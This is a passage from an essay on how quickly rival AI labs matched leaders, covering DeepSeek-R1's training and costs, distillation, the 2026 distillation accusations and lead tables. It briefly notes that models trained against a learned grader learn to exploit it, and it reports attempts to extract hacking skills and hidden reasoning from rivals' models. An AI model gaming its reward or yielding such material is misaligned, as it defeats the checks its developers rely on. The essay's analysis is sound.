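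Overall, the essay concludes that spillovers help, but not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. It cites an economic estimate that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The essay acknowledges that market value is not the same as ability, but the effect looks too small to cancel a tenfold disadvantage. A company that learned every secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept working.

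The GPT-4 episode fits this view fairly well. Google and Meta had the money to build at OpenAI's scale and Anthropic could raise it, and shared knowledge then let them catch up in about a year. Mistral had much less money and came close to GPT-4 but didn't match it. The important point for Kokotajlo's model is that OpenAI gained little from the discoveries it kept to itself. They gave it a lead of roughly a year when the frontier was moving slowly, and part of that lead was probably just the time rivals needed to acquire chips.

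## September 2024 to January 2025: reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI moved ahead again on 12 September 2024, when it released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. It said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts to make similar ones more likely. It also said the model did better when it spent longer thinking. OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by a hedge fund, released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and published a paper on how it had trained the model.

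Matching o1 was a stronger test of fast-following than matching GPT-4, because rivals had to work out a method that OpenAI was keeping secret, whereas most of what they needed to match GPT-4 was already public. DeepSeek also had less compute than OpenAI and trained on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules.

### What a reasoning model does

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which lets it check a step, notice a mistake or abandon an approach, whereas an ordinary language model begins its answer immediately. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, wrote an average of 711 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem and solved 24.7% of them. R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 8,793 and solved 61.8%. It used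 fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simpler problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Extra computation alone does not explain the difference. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, DeepSeek had GPT-4o try each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. This raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 averaged 79.8% with a single attempt per problem. GPT-4o's attempts were independent, so it could not find an error in one and correct it in the next.

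### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December 2024. DeepSeek produced this base version by training the model to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it is a *mixture of experts*. Many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

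DeepSeek then gave the base model questions whose answers a computer could check. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the model's code against tests. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for presenting its working and answer in the required format, but did not grade the working itself. It avoided using a second neural network as the judge because a model trained for long enough against such a judge learns to exploit its weaknesses.

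To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which its researchers had published earlier in 2024. The model attempts each question several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at 17 × 24, all in the correct format, and only one gives the right answer, 408. The accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If three attempts were correct, each would have an advantage of only about +0.6, so training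 reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when few others are correct. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The usual alternative, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and compute for that network.

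In the actual run, DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer even though the reward did not depend on length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero.

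R1-Zero learned this without worked examples to imitate, but its base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. That training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which matters for OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek trained on its outputs. As a check, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1-preview came out. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. So the method works on a model that cannot have been trained on o1's answers, although 22.3% is far below R1's score. DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models had failed, and it got large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

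R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, most of which it had made by cleaning up R1-Zero's output. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language. The resulting model generated solutions to many more problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, then trained the V3 base model on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning included rewards for helpfulness and safety.

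These later stages improved R1's answers to general requests far more than its mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, only two points above R1-Zero, but its score on AlpacaEval, which tests general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. DeepSeek had already done the hard part of matching o1's reasoning when it trained R1-Zero.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1, which was newer than o1-preview. That version was difficult to access from mainland China, so DeepSeek took most of its scores from OpenAI's reports, and the test conditions may have differed a little.

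| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 (held after R1's release) | 22% | 80% | 75% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
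| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

The two models performed almost equally well in competition mathematics. R1 was less than one question behind out of 15 on the 2025 AIME, which is the better evidence because R1 cannot have seen those problems in training. It had also nearly caught up in programming contests. DeepSeek could automatically check millions of attempts at both kinds of problem.

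R1 was clearly behind o1 in editing code and recalling facts. The 17-point gap on SimpleQA probably comes from the base model, because longer reasoning does not help much with a fact the model never learned. The tie on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence about reasoning, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from October 2024, scored 50.8%, slightly above both. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to test.

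R1 did better in user votes. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in Chatbot Arena's ranking, after the site corrected for the length and formatting of answers. As with GPT-4's followers, the votes probably made the models look closer in ability than they were on difficult work.

### What the six million dollars covered

The cost figure that made R1 famous is mostly the cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put V3's training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours and multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek did the same calculation for R1's reasoning stages in a later revision of the R1 paper.

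| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Generating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | about $5.9 million |

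The V3 report stated that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure is chip hours multiplied by an hourly price, so it also excludes salaries and data, and it is not what DeepSeek paid for its cluster of 2,048 chips. If DeepSeek spent two and a half to three dollars on other runs for every dollar on the final runs, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3 and its copy, its computing bill would have been roughly $20 million to $24 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek has not published the actual ratio.

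Compute is a fairer basis for comparison than money. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives a similar figure for V3's main training run:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Epoch AI estimates that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as R1, but calls this estimate speculative. It assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o and that reasoning training added little compute, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. The true ratio could easily be five or twenty. Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

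R1 took about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute. That was a large saving, but it had precedent. Qwen2.5 72B and Phi-4 had already beaten the original GPT-4 with a fraction of its compute, though neither matched o1.

### Four months or eight and a half

On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first model to reach certain scores, and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach them. By that measure, open-weight models lagged by 4.3 months, the time between the two releases.

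SemiAnalysis estimated a lag twice as long. It combined several tests from the period into one score, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult specialist questions. R1 initially scored 12.1 points below o1. DeepSeek closed the gap only with R1-0528, an improved version released in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

The choice of starting point matters as much as the choice of test:

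| Counting from | To R1, 20 January 2025 | To R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months | 8.5 months |
| o1, version of 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months | 5.3 months |

The shortest figure is about right for competition mathematics, where R1 matched a five-week-old version of o1, but much too short for recalling facts, where R1 had not caught up. A project trying to dominate the others would need broad ability, so the longer lags are more relevant to the single-leader question. Even 8.5 months is about half the 16 months that open-weight models took to pass the original GPT-4 on the ECI.

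Labs can have a model months before they release it. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and OpenAI may also have had o1 for some time before September 2024. The V3 report says that DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3, so one existed by December, before R1's public release and at most about three and a half months after o1-preview.

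Before September, DeepSeek already had GRPO and was developing V3. SemiAnalysis also notes that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on improving answers by using more compute on each question. The 4.3 months therefore measure how long a well-prepared rival took to finish, and a laboratory with no relevant work would have needed longer.

It is hard to tell how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. In one of its best-known publications on reasoning, OpenAI trained a model to grade every step of a solution. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried this approach and dropped it, because they found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. A simpler method worked. OpenAI's most useful contribution may have been to show that long reasoning was worth the effort, much as its GPT-3 results had shown that very large models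 were. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first one did.

Whether DeepSeek copied the method or found it independently made little difference to OpenAI's lead. Like the leader in Kokotajlo's original argument, OpenAI had kept a valuable discovery to itself, but others were already close to making the same discovery.

### The other followers

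Other companies also released reasoning models after OpenAI, some of them before R1. Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024. In DeepSeek's comparison, it scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 63.6% for o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released with o1-preview. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, and the Chinese company Moonshot announced one on the same day as R1. xAI and Anthropic followed in February 2025, so most of OpenAI's main rivals had a reasoning model within six months of o1-preview. Epoch AI notes that some of these companies used several times less compute than OpenAI.

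OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model than o1, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it in April 2025. R1 had matched OpenAI's best released model in some subjects, but not the best model OpenAI was known to have.

R1 also made it easier for other labs to follow, because DeepSeek released the model's weights, its training recipe and several smaller models trained on its outputs. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. But a published recipe did not guarantee success. Meta was far richer than DeepSeek, yet SemiAnalysis blames Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, for ending the momentum that R1 had given open models.

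### How people read R1 at the time

On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value. Many investors seem to have concluded that if a leading model cost $6 million to train, AI companies would need far fewer chips. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The shares later recovered, and the large American companies kept raising their spending on data centres.

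Some people took R1 as proof that no lead in AI can last. Abiri (2025) later defended this view more fully in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He is a law professor who opposes weakening safety rules to win a race with China, and he argues that any lead gained that way would soon vanish. By his figures, the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, nearly twelve times its private investment in AI, yet DeepSeek matched o1 using restricted chips. He compares DeepSeek's $6 million with the roughly $100 million spent by American competitors and infers a fifteen- to twenty-fold gain in efficiency, though he acknowledges that DeepSeek's full costs were probably much higher.

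That efficiency figure is weakly supported because it rests on the cost of a single training run. His main point doesn't depend on it, since the dates and scores show a short lag whatever DeepSeek spent. R1 is weaker evidence about AI leads in general. It shows that a company with a strong base model could work out one missing method within months, but other leads may depend on things that are harder to obtain.

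Others saw DeepSeek as an efficient laboratory following an existing trend. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written the following month, traced V3's mixture of experts to a 2020 Google translation system and Mistral's Mixtral model. DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024, and many more papers on the technique appeared that year. The analysis concluded that V3's design, at least, was not a sudden departure from earlier work, though it noted that this was easier to see in hindsight.

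Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument about cost in an essay that January. He thought V3 was roughly what one would expect given how quickly training costs were falling. He argued that so many companies had caught up with o1 at once because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and companies were still spending little on it, so anyone with a strong base model could afford to join in. He expected this period to end as the leaders spent more. Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But DeepSeek's figures support his account of why it was easy to catch up, since the reasoning stages took only 5% of the chip hours in the table above.

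SemiAnalysis was more dismissive, claiming in 2026 that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. It gave no figures, and "nobody" is surely too strong, but high scores in competition mathematics were a poor guide to what customers would pay for.

The trend explains R1's low cost better than it explains how quickly OpenAI lost its advantage. Secrecy had kept GPT-4 ahead for about a year, at a time when rivals also had to find the chips. It kept o1 ahead for four to nine months, depending on the test, against a company with perhaps a tenth of the compute. R1 is therefore good evidence that a secret method does not keep a leader ahead for long. It is much weaker evidence about a lead in compute, because the reasoning stage still took so little compute that having more chips gave OpenAI little advantage.

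## Training on a rival's outputs, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI could hide how it had trained o1, but anyone who paid for o1's answers could save them and train another model on them. In *distillation*, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This lets a follower catch up without reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff or working out its methods. It also weakens Wei Dai's idea of selling access while keeping the workings secret, because buyers may be able to copy some of a model's ability from its answers, which would reduce the seller's lead.

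### Two meanings of distillation

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). An image-recognition network gives a probability to every label it knows. Shown a photograph of a BMW, it gives nearly all the probability to the correct label, but it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot". These small probabilities reflect what the network has learned about which things are alike. Hinton and colleagues trained a small "student" network to reproduce all of a large "teacher" network's probabilities.

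Because the small probabilities are so close to zero, they hardly affect training. The researchers therefore flattened them with a setting called the temperature, *T*:

probability of label *i* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / sum of exp(*zⱼ* / *T*) over all labels *j*

Here *z* is the raw score the network gives a label. Suppose the scores are 10 for the BMW, 4 for the garbage truck and 0 for the carrot. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and less than 0.01%. At *T* = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can easily learn that a BMW is more like a truck than like a carrot.

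On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After one adjustment to how readily it answered "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

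A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, but customers normally see only the tokens it outputs. An outsider therefore usually has to fine-tune its own model on the teacher model's written answers, which is what most people now mean by distillation. These answers carry less information than the probabilities, since each is only one of many the teacher might have given. A company that distils its own model can use all the probabilities, and frontier developers routinely do this to make cheaper versions for their customers.

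### The imitators of 2023

Researchers at Stanford popularised the second method in March 2023 with Alpaca, a version of Meta's LaMA fine-tuned on answers from an OpenAI model. The team behind Vicuna, a similar project, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Such results encouraged the belief, expressed in the leaked Google memo, that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

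On tests with known answers, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, before imitation training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on more ChatGPT conversations did not raise scores, but starting from a larger base model did.

The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time and the imitator 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. Nearly all of the imitator's answers sounded authoritative. In one example, its explanation of a machine-learning method was well organised but completely wrong. The raters could easily miss such mistakes, and the researchers had removed coding questions because the raters could not check the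 answers reliably.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that LLaMA had less knowledge than ChatGPT, and that a data set perhaps a thousandth the size of LLaMA's original training text could not make up the difference. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Training the same 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions raised its score to 27%, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT on that test. The researchers concluded that a company with a much stronger base model was fairly safe from imitation, but that rivals with equally good base models could easily copy its model's behaviour.

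### What reasoning traces changed

By January 2025 followers had much better base models, and R1 gave them reasoning traces to copy. These are more useful to a student model than ordinary answers because they show how the teacher checked a step or dropped a bad approach, as well as the result. DeepSeek trained several smaller models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared while making R1.

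| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-mini by nine points on AIME. It also far outscored a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning, which reached only 47.0%, according to a case study of R1 in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a small model gains more from copying a strong one than from large-scale reinforcement learning.

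According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made these student models by ordinary fine-tuning on R1's written samples, though Epoch AI says they learned from R1's probabilities. If the paper is right, an outsider who could buy the same text could have made them too.

Epoch AI estimates that the text came to about 4 billion tokens, which is less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on but about 27 times the largest set in the 2023 study. This was probably enough because the Qwen models already knew a good deal of mathematics and mainly needed to learn how to use it at length. This resembles the narrow imitation that had worked in 2023.

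The smallest student model's scores support this explanation. It scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above chance. GPQA Diamond questions require a lot of scientific knowledge, which a 1.5-billion-parameter model has little room to store.

OpenAI sold access to o1's answers but not to its full reasoning traces. Other developers still trained models on the answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others to make the breakthroughs.

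R1's release made OpenAI's secrecy about o1 less useful. Anyone could run R1 and generate as many reasoning traces as their computers allowed, including the token probabilities, so later followers didn't need o1.

### OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek

Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, but did not publish the evidence. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly.

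That statement covers only the base model's training text, not the examples DeepSeek used to tune V3 afterwards. So DeepSeek could be telling the truth about the base model and still have used OpenAI's outputs later. DeepSeek's experiment with the older Alibaba model cannot show how good R1 would have been without text from OpenAI's models.

Some outsiders have looked for signs of copying by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give this, having heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models had been trained on text from DeepSeek's. Shared phrasing is weak evidence of deliberate distillation because models can also pick it up from the large amount of AI-written text on the web.

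### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission. Anthropic made larger claims in a second report in September.

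| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million (June and July) |

The September figures appear in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The second report named MiniMax again, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime. It alleged that Alibaba had used Claude for research on model design and reinforcement learning as well as for training data. If so, a follower would be benefiting from the leader's model as a research tool, which is separate from distillation.

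Anthropic said it had matched account and network records to the companies, and in some cases to individual staff. It added that other firms had seen the same activity on their own services. Outsiders cannot check these claims without Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it argued in February that distillation was a reason to keep export controls on chips.

Even if the counts are right, they do not measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, suggested that an exchange in MiniMax's campaign might average 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI used this figure to estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the models it distilled from R1. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. At 10,000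 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek would total only 1.5 billion tokens, which could have helped with particular skills but would hardly account for a whole model's abilities.

According to the February report, Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this account is right, a distilling company can start learning from a better model almost as soon as the leader releases it.

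Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes and denied that distillation was responsible, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. OpenAI has separately linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models.

### How governments responded

OpenAI warned American lawmakers in 2026 that DeepSeek was targeting its models, and the US government began to treat distillation as a trade and security matter. In July, Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Straits Times reported that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions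 against firms whose covert, large-scale distillation amounted to theft.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation to train V3 and R1. That allegation is compatible with DeepSeek's published statement only if the distilled text went into the later tuning.

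For some time, the US government did little to punish the companies. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. But officials held the listing back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, no Chinese developer of open-weight models had been added to the list over distillation.

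The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts serve the interests of the people giving them. If the American official is right, parity in these years owed much to access that the leaders could have restricted.

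### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* tried to estimate the effect of distillation. Models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models that had used more pre-training compute, several times as much when compared on GPQA Diamond and hundreds of times as much or more when compared on MATH. Because the two results differed so much, Epoch was cautious about relying on either.

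Broader evidence suggested smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other parts of its training may have helped, so Epoch treated sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and do only slightly worse on many tests.

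Epoch concluded, with little confidence, that distillation might reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and distillation triples the follower's effective compute, the leader still has an advantage of more than three to one. Distillation could therefore explain why a company with less compute stays close to the leader, but not why it would catch up.

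Epoch gave four reservations:

1. Small students cannot hold everything a large teacher knows. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities.
2. Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so their scores can overstate their general ability. OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts.
3. Leading companies could keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.
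4. Copying is unlikely to give a model reliable reasoning in many different settings. A follower probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning, with the compute and test environments it requires.

The last reservation need not conflict with DeepSeek's finding that copying beat reinforcement learning, because that experiment used small models, tested mostly mathematics, and had a stronger teacher available. In work such as operating software over many steps, a model has to recover from its own mistakes, and its teacher's successful attempts may contain few of those mistakes.

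### What a follower loses when access is harder

The best test would be to cut followers off from rivals' outputs and see how much they slow down. Something like this began in late 2026, but not in a way that allows the effect to be measured. Reuters reported that Zhipu had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

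On 19 November, a new American rule also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The same source thought this could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, and Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all such computing power. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that losing distillation would make it harder for companies to improve their existing models, while a shortage of chips would delay the large training runs needed for new ones.

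A follower may also have to train on the outputs of a model that the leader has already surpassed. According to Infobae, Anthropic said that Zhipu had tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

Even without safeguards, a distilling follower has to wait for the leader to sell its model:

lag behind the leader's best model ≥ time the leader withholds it + time the follower needs to train on its answers

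OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. A follower that matched it two months after the release would have seemed two months behind but would really have been nine months behind. If OpenAI had never sold access to GPT-4, rivals could not have distilled it at all. Rivals can also lose access to models that were already available. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had shut off its two strongest models after the US government placed them under export controls.

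Distillation alone also gives a follower little chance of overtaking the leader. The students above finished slightly behind their teachers at both recognising digits and solving competition problems, and Gudibande and colleagues expected an imitator to be roughly limited by the ability of the model it copied. A follower might combine the best skills of several teachers, or use distillation to get close and then improve through its own reinforcement learning, with a computer checking the answers and no teacher needed. But any progress beyond its teachers would have to come from its own research and compute.

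A leader can protect itself from distillation by withholding its best model, but it then gives up the revenue from selling that model. Christiano argued in 2019 that this would be a poor bargain, because rivals that did sell would have more to spend on computing power. His argument is weaker if a developer can earn more, or learn more, by using the model internally than by selling it.

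## How far behind the followers were in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how far the followers trailed in 2025 and 2026 range from a couple of weeks to ten months, partly because they compare different groups. Some measure the gap between the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others measure how far Chinese developers trail American ones, or how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The Chinese and open-weight gaps overlap heavily, because nearly all the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The gap between the leading companies was the smallest, and it bears most directly on the single-leader question.

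### Which company led

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the top of its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, none of which stayed there longer than 98 days. This sounds as if the lead kept passing from company to company, but OpenAI often overtook itself. Grouping the records by company gives fewer and longer leads:

| Company in front | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
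| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
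| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 (end of count) | 180 |

The lead changed companies only eight times, and OpenAI held it for 1,014 of the 1,183 days, or 86%. Its longest lead after GPT-4's lasted 216 days, as the top model went from o3 to o3-pro, GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro. Whenever another company took the lead, OpenAI regained it within three months. The least certain date for a change of lead is 9 April 2024, which assumes that OpenAI's update to GPT-4 Turbo that day passed Claude 3 Opus. If OpenAI didn't regain the lead until GPT-4o in May, its share is 83%.

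But a lead often meant very little, because the order at the top can change whenever Epoch AI recalculates old scores to include new models and benchmarks. In an edition with data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. On those scores, Google would have kept the lead until February 2026, and OpenAI's share would fall to 81%. In the May 2026 edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in February and March. By June, the recalculated scores had removed both Google leads.

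How long OpenAI's rivals took to match each of its models is a better guide to the gap. These lags use the June 2026 scores:

| OpenAI model | Released | ECI | First rival to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | xAI, Grok 4 | 2.8 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
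| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 months |
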